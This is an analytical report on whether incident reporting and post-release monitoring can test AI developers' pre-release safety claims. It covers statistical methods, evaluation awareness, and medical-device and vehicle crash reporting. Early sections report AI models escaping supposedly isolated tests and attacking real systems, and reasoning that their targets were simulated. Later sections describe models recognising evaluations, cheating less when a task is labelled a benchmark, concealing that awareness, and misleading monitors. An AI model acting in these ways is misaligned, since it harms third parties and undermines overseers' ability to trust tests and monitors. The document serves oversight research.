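The clearest failure was in the companies' claims about containment. OpenAI described its test environment as highly isolated even in the statement announcing the escape, and Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access. This matters for release safety because a developer that wrongly believes its tests are isolated may misread the results as well as endanger other people.

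The incidents also exposed a weakness in developers' accounts of their models' behaviour. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. It had reported milder forms of the behaviour in system cards, but had never tried a hacking exercise that gave conflicting evidence about whether the targets were real and could not be solved within the permitted limits. The faulty setup had caused a distribution shift during testing.

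Anthropic then had to withdraw part of its first explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe that everything they attacked was simulated. To test this, it later re-ran Mythos 5 from various points in the incident, varying the evidence that the targets were real. Clearer evidence didn't meaningfully change the model's behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness.

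The company had also been encouraged that its newest model stopped the attack on its own. When the company re-ran that case, the model continued the attack in more than half of the runs.

An incident report filed within a few days of discovery would have contained the July explanation. This is a good argument for the Code's intermediate and final reports, which require a developer to find the root cause and allow time to do so. In California, where amending a report is optional, the first explanation could have remained the official one.

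Anthropic's figures also show how much a failure rate depends on the situations models are put in. Six of the 141,006 runs in its first search involved an intrusion, or about one in 23,500. In a simulation of its own scenario, however, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Both rates can be right because very few of the 141,006 runs would have put a model in such a tempting position. The rate for two newer models in the simulation was about 30%, and they acted harmfully only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. Since they were correct, the result may not predict what they would do to a real company.

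The safeguards were switched off in all of these incidents, so the incidents do not contradict what the companies say about the safeguards on their released products. OpenAI reports that the tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when a model runs with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. Anthropic found that the safeguards on one of its released models would have blocked the three main intrusions. Both claims are based on new tests, and only evidence from ordinary use can confirm them. One reason for caution is that a type of monitor Anthropic had recently introduced would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning misled the monitor into treating the incident as if nothing real was at stake.

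Hardly any of this evidence became public through a legal duty to monitor or report. Hugging Face, the victim of the first incident, announced it, and outside researchers found the wiki edits and the RubyGems activity. Anthropic searched its records voluntarily. The state's figure of 80 incidents is a partial exception because OpenAI allegedly gave it to the attorney general's office, but the resulting case doesn't rest on SB 53.

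The AI Office could not enforce the EU rules during most of these events, because it gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August. Its files are confidential, so OpenAI may have given officials information in its report on Hugging Face that the public still doesn't have. The law may also have indirectly encouraged companies to be open, because they have less to gain from silence when they expect questions from a regulator.

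Still, companies for now largely decide how, when and what to report, as Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script*. In September OpenAI announced an internal framework for reporting misaligned behaviour faster, and Anthropic is setting up a regular process with published criteria. Both are welcome, but Arnold and Llerena point out that under voluntary reporting, the companies that offer the most information attract the most scrutiny. OpenAI's technical report, for example, will presumably help the lawyers suing the company. The report answered many of the questions Arnold and Llerena had posed in July, including how OpenAI detected the breach and whether anything similar had happened before. SB 53 wouldn't have required the company to answer any of them.

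Anthropic took about a day to find intrusions that had gone unnoticed since April, and it looked only because OpenAI had publicly disclosed its own incident. A routine search of test logs might have found them within days. Measure 3.5 of the Code doesn't clearly require such searches, because it concerns models already on the market, but OpenAI's proposed amendment to SB 53 probably would.

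## Testing a pre-release claim with the evidence collected

In the break-ins of 2026, a single intrusion was enough to disprove the claim that a test was isolated. But most pre-release claims are about how often something happens, and a single event rarely settles those. To test a claim like that, somebody has to count the events, estimate how many the count missed, and compare the result with the developer's figure.

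Neither the EU rules nor SB 53 sets out a method for testing a pre-release claim against the evidence collected. But the statistics are fairly simple, and a developer, auditor or authority with the data could apply them.

### Turning the claim into a number

Suppose a company is about to release an AI agent for office work, such as booking appointments and filing forms. The company's staff worry that the agent will sometimes tell users it has finished a task when it hasn't. They give it 3,000 realistic tasks, find no false reports of success, and write in the system card that the agent "reliably reports its progress".

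Nobody could test a company's claim that its AI agent is reliable, because the company could call almost any record reliable. A testable claim would specify the event, the use and the rate. For example, the company could claim that the agent falsely reports success in no more than 1 in 100,000 office tasks that customers give it. The definition of the use matters because, if the claim covered only tasks under ten minutes, the company could dismiss any failure on a longer one.

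The 3,000 tests don't support a rate that low. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of 3,000 passes in a row is (1 − p)^3000. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 0.1%, so the tests rule out rates above 0.1% with 95% confidence. The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation. It puts the upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n after n tests with no failures. The company would need about 300,000 tests without a failure to support its claim.

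The bound is about 1 in 1,700 for the forklift agent that obeyed 5,000 stop commands in testing. If its developer had stated that figure instead of writing that the agent obeys stop commands, an investigator could have compared it directly with the failure rate in real warehouses.

The company should also decide in advance what result would contradict its claim. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 leaves this unclear. In one biology exercise, graders estimated that experts would have needed 15 working days to do the same work without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Anthropic concluded that the model hadn't reached its higher threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz agreed, but wanted to know what number would have changed the company's mind.

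A numerical threshold is easier to dispute. Anthropic stated that internal use of the model did not double the speed of its AI research. Mowshowitz pointed to an estimate of 1.88, with an interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and argued that the company couldn't rule out a factor of two. The day after the release, Anthropic acknowledged that it had met the threshold, though it based this on progress it expected from future models.

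### How many incident reports to expect

An authority that receives no incident reports about the office agent might conclude that the claim was right. Whether it should depends on how many reports it would have received if the claim were wrong:

expected reports = true event rate × exposure × chance that an event causes reportable harm × chance that the harm is detected and attributed

The exposure here is the number of office tasks that customers give the agent. Suppose it is 10 million a month. Suppose also that one in 10,000 false reports of success leads to reportable harm, such as a patient missing treatment that the agent never booked, and that in 10% of those cases someone notices the harm and traces it to the agent.

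| | If the true rate is 1 in 1,000 | If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, as claimed |
|---|---|---|
| False reports of success a month | 10,000 | 100 |
| Cases of reportable harm a month | 1 | 0.01 |
| Expected incident reports a month | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Chance of no incident report in a month | 90% | 99.9% |
| Chance of no incident report in a year | 30% | 99% |

A month without reports is therefore almost no evidence either way. A year without them is weak evidence for the claim, since it is about three times as likely if the claim is true as it is if the agent fails a hundred times as often as its developer claimed. The authority would have to wait 30 months to have a 95% chance of receiving a report about an agent that fails that often, and the company would probably have replaced the model by then.

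One incident report would be much more informative than a year without one, because such a report is roughly a hundred times as likely at the higher rate. But this conclusion depends on the other numbers in the formula. If a false report of success caused reportable harm once in 100 cases instead of once in 10,000, an agent that met its claim would also produce 0.1 incident reports a month.

The exposure must also match the claim. If the company also runs a chatbot and divides the agent's failures by all 200 million uses of its products instead of the 10 million office tasks, the failure rate will appear 20 times lower than it is. For a claim about misuse, the exposure is the number of dangerous requests, which may be a tiny share of all conversations.

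### Reviewing a random sample

The company could get a much better answer within weeks by reviewing 100,000 randomly chosen tasks. It would probably use a monitor, which is software (often another language model) that reads the record of each task and flags those where the agent seems to have falsely reported success. Suppose the monitor catches 80% of false reports but wrongly flags 0.1% of the other tasks.

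| True rate | Real events in the sample | Events the monitor catches | False alarms | Tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 80 | About 100 | About 180 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 0.8 on average | About 100 | About 101 |

The company can easily tell 80 from 0.8, but only if people check the flagged tasks. If it only counted flags, an agent that met its claim would seem to fail about once per 1,000 tasks, a hundred times the claimed rate. Checking 180 records by hand might take a few days. Dividing the number of confirmed cases by the detection rate then gives an estimate of the true number, in this case 80 / 0.8 = 100.

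The company can now announce, before it looks at the data, that four or more confirmed cases would contradict the claim, because the chance of finding that many is less than 1% if the claim is right. With this rule, it would have about a 96% chance of detecting an agent that fails ten times as often as claimed, but only about an 8% chance of detecting one that fails twice as often. Reliably detecting the smaller error would take a sample of roughly 3 million tasks instead of 100,000.

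All of this relies on the 80% detection rate, which the company has to estimate by testing the monitor on cases where the company already knows the answer. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) did something similar for a monitor that looks for cheating in the institute's own tests. Staff picked out examples of cheating by hand and measured how many the monitor missed. UK AISI still advises treating the monitor's counts as lower bounds.

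A small set of known cases leaves a lot of uncertainty about a monitor's detection rate. If the office agent's monitor caught 32 of 40 known cases, the 95% interval for its detection rate would run from about 65% to 90%. The 80 confirmed cases could then represent about 90 to 120 events, even before allowing for chance in the sample. A claim of 1 in 100,000 would still fail, but the uncertainty could matter if the claim were closer to the truth.

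Anthropic had only four known intrusions against which to check its search of 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, Claude reviewed those, and according to Anthropic the search found all four intrusions again. This is somewhat reassuring, but a search that caught only half of such incidents would still have a 6% chance of finding all four. All four also came from tests built by the same partner, so the search might be worse at finding other kinds of incidents.

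### How OpenAI's forecasts compared with real use

OpenAI has come closest to carrying out this whole procedure on a real product. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast how often new versions of ChatGPT would misbehave and then measured how often those versions did (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*).

The researchers took users' conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader counted the misbehaviour in these replies to produce the forecast. After the release, the same grader counted misbehaviour in the new model's real replies. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from August 2025 to March 2026.

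Software removed identifying details from the conversations beforehand, and the researchers published only overall rates. They used data only from people who had agreed to let OpenAI use it to improve its models, and left out business accounts, coding tools and conversations with attached files. These restrictions protect privacy, but they also exclude many of the uses that matter most for safety.

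For GPT-5.4 the researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The table gives five of them, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Misrepresenting whether work is complete | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
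| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was very good. OpenAI would have learned from it that the problem was about to triple. Calculator hacking is when a model uses its web browser to do a sum and then behaves as if it had searched the web. The forecast for it was 21 times too low. If OpenAI had published that forecast as a claim about the model, two weeks of data from real use would have been enough to disprove it.

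Across three releases, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The researchers also looked at 13 cases in which the rate of some kind of harmful content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Their method predicted the direction correctly in 12, while OpenAI's usual tests, which reuse prompts that caused trouble in the past, were right in only seven.

The forecasts looked less impressive when compared with simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. They did better in 11 of the 20 categories, and the main statistical test found no overall advantage. They were mostly useful when a rate changed a lot, doing better in 8 of 11 such categories. Those categories matter most to a developer that wants to know whether a new model is worse than the old one.

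The study is also a good example of registering a prediction in advance. The researchers registered their forecasts, hypotheses and scoring rules on 6 March 2026, before the release. They later improved the method and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after GPT-5.4's release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. They then found two mistakes in the figures they compared the method against, and correcting them made the method look worse. They published the results at all three stages. Neither the EU rules nor SB 53 requires a developer to register a forecast like this.

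The researchers also calculated how common a new kind of misbehaviour would have to be for them to find it. They assumed that their audit would detect anything that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 replies, so they could expect to find a new behaviour that occurred in at least 1 in 35,000 replies. In a product that gives a billion replies a week, a slightly rarer behaviour could still occur more than 25,000 times in that week.

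OpenAI concedes that outside evaluators generally can't get this kind of evidence, because companies can't usually share private conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's own recent data. A university or an authority could use public data to make a rough forecast for any company's model, but it would need the company's data to check that forecast.

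### Forecasting failures too rare for the test set

The rule of three ignores useful information because it treats a test that the model passed easily the same as one it would have failed on the next attempt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how likely each prompt is to produce the bad behaviour. A request for instructions to make a dangerous chemical might succeed only once in 10,000 tries, so a single try would almost certainly make the model look safe.

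The method focuses on the most dangerous prompts. The highest probability p that one should expect to find among n prompts grows with n. The researchers convert p into a score, −log(−log p), and find that the score for the most dangerous 1/n of prompts rises roughly linearly with log n. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it to predict the results for a much larger number of prompts.

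Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten. That is a wide margin, but by the rule of three, 900 tests without a failure would only have shown that the failure rate was probably below 1 in 300. Their method helps with the scale of use, but it doesn't address distribution shift, because it assumes that people will send the same kinds of prompts in use as in testing. They also checked their forecasts against more prompts written by a language model, not against prompts from real customers.

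Developers can also search directly for rare behaviour before release. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for generating realistic examples of a chosen behaviour, such as a model suddenly switching language. None of the earlier training methods it tested beat the simple baseline of sampling replies until the behaviour appears and then training the model on those examples. This baseline needs the behaviour to appear often enough to collect examples, so developers will still discover some rare failures only after release.

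### Ruling out other explanations

When a result contradicts a claim, the original test may not be at fault. The developer may have changed the product, customers may be using it differently, or the monitor may have improved.

Williams and colleagues used two comparisons to separate some of these explanations. They first had GPT-5.4 write new replies to conversations from when it was on the market, and compared the misbehaviour in the new replies with the misbehaviour in its real ones. The users' messages were the same, so any difference had to come from the test setup. They then compared GPT-5.4's replies to old and new conversations in the same setup, which isolated the effect of changes in what people asked.

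The test setup caused most of the largest errors. If it had matched the real product perfectly, the worst remaining forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main problem was that the software they used to generate replies differed from ChatGPT's, which they have since fixed. This is encouraging for developers, who can repair a test setup but can't control what their users ask.

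Rates also varied while a single model was on the market. For the typical category, they varied more during that time than from one model to the next, possibly because OpenAI had adjusted the models' standing instructions. A developer that checks its claim against one unusually good week could easily be misled, so it should spread its sample over several months.

A better monitor can make an agent seem to fail more often. If the office agent's monitor improves from a 40% to an 80% detection rate, the number of confirmed cases will double even though the agent hasn't changed. The company can check for this by running the new monitor on old records, if it has kept them. Conversely, if the company adds a filter a month after release and failures fall tenfold, the average for the year may hide the fact that the original claim was wrong. The company should record the date of every change to the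 monitor or safeguards and calculate a separate rate for each period.

A claim can be false even when there is an innocent explanation for the evidence against it. If the company claimed a failure rate for all of its customers' office tasks, and customers start giving the agent much longer tasks, the claim may have been true in January but false by June. The company can still use the explanation to decide whether to retrain the agent or only warn customers about long tasks.

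### When models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is an especially problematic explanation for a gap between a model's behavior in tests and in use, because it can affect every test of a certain kind at once. In a pre-release test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it might be in an evaluation, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026).

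A model may suspect that it is being tested and still behave as it would anywhere else, so the 96% doesn't show that the results were wrong. How often the suspicion changes what the model does is more important. In its own review, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives almost no estimate of how much its model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

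In a small experiment, peralice (2026), *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured the change directly by giving models a task that they could complete by taking an illegitimate shortcut. Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, took the shortcut 34% of the time, but only 7% of the time when a line at the start of the prompt identified the task as part of a benchmark. The same line barely changed the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1, which fell from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative because it comes from a couple of days' work on one task. If the effect is general, a developer that tested only in obvious benchmarks could underestimate cheating by a factor of almost five.

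Believing it is in a test can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software during one of the AI Security Institute's tests. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model frequently reasoned, without good reason, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even if the model seems to think that nothing is real.

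A developer can't reliably correct for evaluation awareness by looking for it in the model's written reasoning. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in the AI Security Institute's testing, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%, so the newer model recognised tests more often and mentioned it much less. Anthropic accepts that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

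Evidence from use is most valuable here because real use rarely resembles a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real conversations. It classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from every group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. GPT-5.2's reasoning explicitly mentioned an evaluation in 27% of tests for scheming, compared with about one in 5,600 real conversations.

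A developer can use this difference without knowing what the model believed. Suppose a coding agent cheats on 7% of the company's tests but on 30% of similar tasks from customers. The company's claim about the agent's honesty was wrong, whatever the reason. The tasks have to be similar, since customers may be asking for harder tasks.

The simulated conversations in OpenAI's study looked almost as natural as real ones, with 5.1% classified as tests, so developers may be able to get some of the same benefit before release. Realistic simulation is harder for agents because their tools must respond as they would in real work. Using about 120,000 records of its employees' coding tasks, OpenAI had another model imitate the tools' responses. At first, a model asked to pick out the real record chose the simulated one only 12% of the time. After the researchers gave the imitating model more information,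 such as a copy of the original code, this rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce.

Evidence from use may become less reliable too. Monitors often depend on a model's written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring work are weakening, some faster than they expected. If a new model writes down less of its reasoning, the monitor will catch fewer cases, and the developer may conclude that behaviour has improved when only the detection rate has fallen. The developer therefore needs a new estimate of the detection rate for each new model.

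### Claims that counting can't settle

Catastrophes are too rare for their risk to be estimated by counting them. By the rule of three, it would take about 3,000 years of use without a catastrophe to show that a model's yearly risk was below 1 in 1,000. If 20 equally risky models were in use at once, it would still take 150 years. Simulated use has the same limit. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations probably won't appear in a simulation of 1 million.

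The usual response is to break the path to a catastrophe into steps and multiply their probabilities. Suppose a terrorist gets past the model's safeguards in 1 of 1,000 attempts, then obtains working instructions 1 time in 100, and then carries them out 1 time in 100. The risk per attempt is 1 in 10 million. Monitoring can measure the first probability well and sometimes the second.

But the multiplication is only valid if success at one step doesn't make success at the next more likely. People skilled enough to get past the safeguards are probably better than average at the other steps. If their chances at the second and third steps are 1 in 10 each, the risk is 1 in 100,000, a hundred times higher. A developer could measure each step accurately for the average user and still greatly underestimate the total risk.

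Safeguards can also hide what a model is able to do. Suppose a developer claims that its model lacks the knowledge to help make a nerve agent, and its filters block all 50,000 requests for such help in the first year. This is strong evidence that the filters work, but it doesn't show whether the model has that knowledge. If the developer later relaxes the filters because "there has never been a case of misuse", it will be relying on an untested claim about the model.

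Finally, someone has to be able to tell which outputs were bad, which can be as hard for general-purpose models as it is for hiring software. A grader can see that the office agent never sent an email it claimed to have sent, but not whether a user became ill after following some medical advice or whether an ordinary piece of code was used in a cyberattack. The graders in OpenAI's study judged only the conversation and the model's reasoning, so even a perfect version of that study would measure the model's behavior, not how much harm it caused.

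### Which claims the required evidence could test

The table considers only the evidence that developers must collect or disclose, although a careful developer could test more of its claims than the law requires. A claim is testable if that evidence would probably reveal a large error. It is partly testable if the evidence would do so only when the developer also took an optional step or a reportable incident happened to expose the error. The column for high-risk systems assumes that the postponed duties are in force.

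In most of these cases, only the developer and sometimes an authority would see the evidence, so the public could not test the claim.

| Pre-release claim | AI Act, high-risk systems | AI Act, Article 55 with the Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system is right 92% of the time | Testable where the provider learns which outputs were right, and partly testable elsewhere | Not a required claim | Not a required claim |
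| The remaining risk to health, safety and rights is acceptable | Partly testable. Monitoring can reveal new harms, but the Act sets no maximum level of risk | Not a required claim in this form | Not a required claim |
| The model cannot carry out a certain kind of attack | Not a required claim | Testable, because outside evaluators can try the version with the fewest safeguards. Only partly testable if the model is exempt as "similarly safe or safer" | Partly testable. A reportable incident could disprove it, but the developer doesn't have to look for other evidence |
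| Safeguards fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 dangerous requests | Not a required claim | Partly testable. The developer must monitor, but doesn't have to review a random sample or estimate what it missed | Not testable, because developers don't have to count failures |
| The model rarely deceives its developer | Not a required claim | Partly testable, for the same reason as safeguard failures | Partly testable, through incident reports and summaries of internal use, neither of which has to state the exposure |
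| The risk of a catastrophe is low or acceptable | Not a required claim | Not testable directly, though evidence from use can disprove some of the premises | Not testable, unless a catastrophe or a reportable warning sign occurs |

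## What mandatory reports on medical devices and automated vehicles have shown

For years, US companies have had to report harm from AI-enabled medical devices and automated vehicles. Their reports are the best available evidence of whether mandatory reporting can test what developers claimed before release.

Mandatory reports on medical devices have rarely provided a test of a manufacturer's claims. Crash reports did allow a good test of one company's automated vehicles, but only because the company voluntarily disclosed their mileage.

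### The FDA's database of adverse events

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires device manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions, usually within 30 days. Importers and facilities such as hospitals also have reporting duties. The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE, which also includes voluntary reports from patients and clinicians.

Manufacturers have to report a malfunction when a repeat of it would probably kill or seriously injure someone. The FDA therefore receives reports of near misses, which the EU and California mostly don't require. For example, the database contains two reports of a remote heart monitoring system that failed to send emergency alerts to the right people, but neither failure led to severe harm.

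*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) matched the FDA's database of device reports to 823 AI devices and found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. About 91% concerned malfunctions. The total averages about 67 reports a year, so a duty to report near misses did not flood the FDA with reports about AI. But the low number could also mean that many problems went unreported. For instance, doctors who find a tool useless may ignore it rather than report it.

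About 63% of the reports concerned two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor. Babic and colleagues warn against concluding that these products were unusually bad. Nobody knows how often people used each device, and the two manufacturers may have been more diligent about reporting.

The reports also lacked basic facts. The location of the event was missing from all of them, the date from 32%, and the reporter's occupation from 30%. For medical devices in general, the date was missing from about 22% of reports and the occupation from about 13%. Only two reports were classified as deaths, and according to both, the device wasn't responsible. Another was of an injury blamed on a heart-scan product after a false negative, but the manufacturer later traced the error to a human analyst.

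Even complete and accurate reports would miss some of the most important failures. Suppose a device estimates an 80% chance of a disease for each of 100 patients, and only 30 of them have it. The device is badly wrong, since about 80 would have the disease if its estimates were accurate. But no single patient's result is clearly a malfunction, because even with accurate estimates, about one in five of these patients would be healthy. Finding the error requires comparing predictions with outcomes for the whole group, which the FDA's reporting system doesn't do.

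The database also can't show how common a problem is, because, as *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* points out, problems may be under-reported. Babic and colleagues would like manufacturers to send the FDA quarterly updates on how their devices perform and on changes in how people use them. These updates would be much more useful than more individual reports for testing a device's declared accuracy.

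### Recalls soon after clearance

Recalls are better evidence that something was wrong with a product, because a company has to decide that the problem needs correcting. Recalls of AI devices are particularly interesting because many of these devices reached the market with little clinical testing. Most went through the FDA's 510(k) pathway, which requires a manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to an existing one but doesn't require a prospective trial, in which researchers test the device on new patients. According to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, some of the existing devices used for comparison also lack rigorous clinical validation.

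Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, looked up 950 AI devices in the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them a total of 182 times. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of these recalls.

About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. The pattern is similar for the risk per device, which a few devices with many recalls can't distort in the same way. An estimated 3.4% of devices had a recall within one year and 8.2% within five, so about two-fifths of the five-year risk fell in the first year.

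The researchers also found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7). This suggests that better testing before release could have caught some of the problems. A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found weaker evidence. It followed 903 devices until August 2024, and manufacturers recalled 43 of them.

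| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

The raw recall rates differ by a factor of three, but the gap shrank once the researchers accounted for other differences between the devices. They estimated that a typical device had a one-year recall risk of 3.7% with a clinical study and 4.9% without one, and the ranges around these estimates overlapped heavily. Hardware, which Lee and colleagues hadn't adjusted for, is one likely reason for the difference. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of standalone software. The link between missing validation and recalls is therefore plausible but not settled.

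*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) found that only four of the 13 recalled devices with a clinical study had information about the study's design.

Ren and colleagues also found that 29 of the 43 recalled devices had no matching adverse-event report in MAUDE, and 22 of those 29 had no safety notice from any of 18 European countries either. They matched records by manufacturer and device name, so they may have missed some. Still, manufacturers probably learned about many of the problems in other ways, such as through their own testing or complaints that never became reports.

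The most frequently reported problems with the recalled devices involved how they were used, including in ways the manufacturer did not expect. This is consistent with distribution shift, but the category also includes ordinary user error.

Neither study compared a device's accuracy in use with the accuracy its manufacturer had claimed. A recall for diagnostic errors shows that a device gave wrong results, but not how far its accuracy fell below the claim. A device promised to be 90% accurate might have been right 89% of the time or only 60%. Lee and colleagues also couldn't count problems that manufacturers fixed with software updates not labelled as recalls. Such updates may be the usual way to correct an AI product.

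### The Standing General Order on crashes

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles since 2021. Its Standing General Order covers automated driving systems, which can do all the driving under at least some conditions, and Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while a human driver supervises. A crash counts if the system was engaged at any time during the crash or the 30 seconds before it.

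NHTSA changed its crash-reporting rules in June 2025. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) gives companies five days to report a crash in which someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the same deadline applies if a vehicle had to be towed.

Companies report less serious crashes of automated driving systems monthly. Most of these crashes now have to be reported only if the expected property damage exceeds $1,000. A crash with less damage still counts if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved, so the change mainly exempts minor crashes in which someone else hit the automated vehicle. The amendment also removed most duplicate reports. These changes sensibly reduce work, but anyone comparing crash counts from before and after June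 2025 has to account for them.

NHTSA's crash-reporting order is stricter than the new AI laws in several ways. A company's deadline starts when it receives any information about a crash, even from an unverified news story. NHTSA publishes the reports, and companies can ask to keep only three fields confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating within its intended conditions, and the description of the crash. A company that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. The order lasts until April 2028, unless NHTSA extends it.

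### Why crash counts could not give rates

NHTSA's crash-reporting order doesn't require companies to state how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* therefore warns that a company could report more crashes than a competitor because its vehicles drove many more miles.

Crash counts are hard to interpret without mileage, as a July 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by car insurers, shows. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports 89 crashes involving Waymo's vehicles that a person would probably have reported to the police, 50 involving Cruise's and 10 involving Zoox's. Only Waymo had provided its driverless mileage, so Zoox's ten crashes could mean that its cars were very safe or that they hardly drove.

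Counts can also mix trivial events with serious ones. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reported that federal records listed 797 crashes involving Waymo's vehicles in six months. According to Waymo, in 41% of the company's reported crashes, the impact changed the speed of either vehicle by less than one mile per hour.

Detection rates differ between manufacturers too. Companies running driverless fleets usually know about a crash almost immediately, because the cars carry many sensors and send back data. Most Level 2 cars belong to private owners, and a manufacturer that receives little data from them may hear about a crash only if the owner complains. NHTSA acknowledges that a manufacturer with better data may therefore report more crashes. Its cars would appear more dangerous because the company detected more of their crashes.

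*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for driverless cars and human drivers. This comparison doesn't require mileage data, so it can include every company that files reports. It could show that a larger share of one group's crashes happen at intersections, but not which group crashes more often.

### Waymo's crash rate and the human benchmark

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) calculated Waymo's crash rate by combining its crash reports from 2021 to 2024 with the mileage it had voluntarily disclosed. They removed duplicates and any incident that wasn't a real crash, wasn't on a public road or didn't involve engaged automation. They then read the descriptions of the remaining 736 crashes, from all companies, and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. A crash that deployed an airbag met this standard, for example,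 but one where a person complained of pain and then left the scene did not. Only 22% of the crashes met it.

Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles without a driver, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same places and years had 4.06 per million miles, according to Smart Cities Dive. At that rate, human drivers would have had about 203 crashes over the same distance, so the difference is much too large to be due to chance. The researchers' judgement about which crashes to count is a larger source of uncertainty, but they would have had to wrongly exclude about 140 driverless Waymo crashes to close the gap.

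Waymo publishes its own comparison, most recently for 271.3 million miles up to June 2026. The table shows Waymo's results alongside those of the IIHS study and two earlier analyses. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the analysis based on insurance claims, and Claims Journal (2026) reports the one covering 56.7 million miles.

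| Analysis | Driverless miles | Outcome | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | Claims for injuries | 92% fewer |
| IIHS | About 50 million | Crashes a person would report to the police | 68% fewer |
| IIHS | About 50 million | Crashes with an injury | 81% fewer |
| Waymo, earlier | 56.7 million | Crashes with an injury | 79% fewer |
| Waymo, latest | 271.3 million | Crashes with an injury | 82% fewer |
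| Waymo, latest | 271.3 million | Crashes with a serious injury or death | 95% fewer |

These results aren't independent, because the studies cover many of the same miles. The IIHS study is best seen as an outside check on Waymo's analysis rather than new evidence. The latest figures do add new evidence, since almost four-fifths of their miles were driven after the 56.7-million-mile analysis, and the result barely changed.

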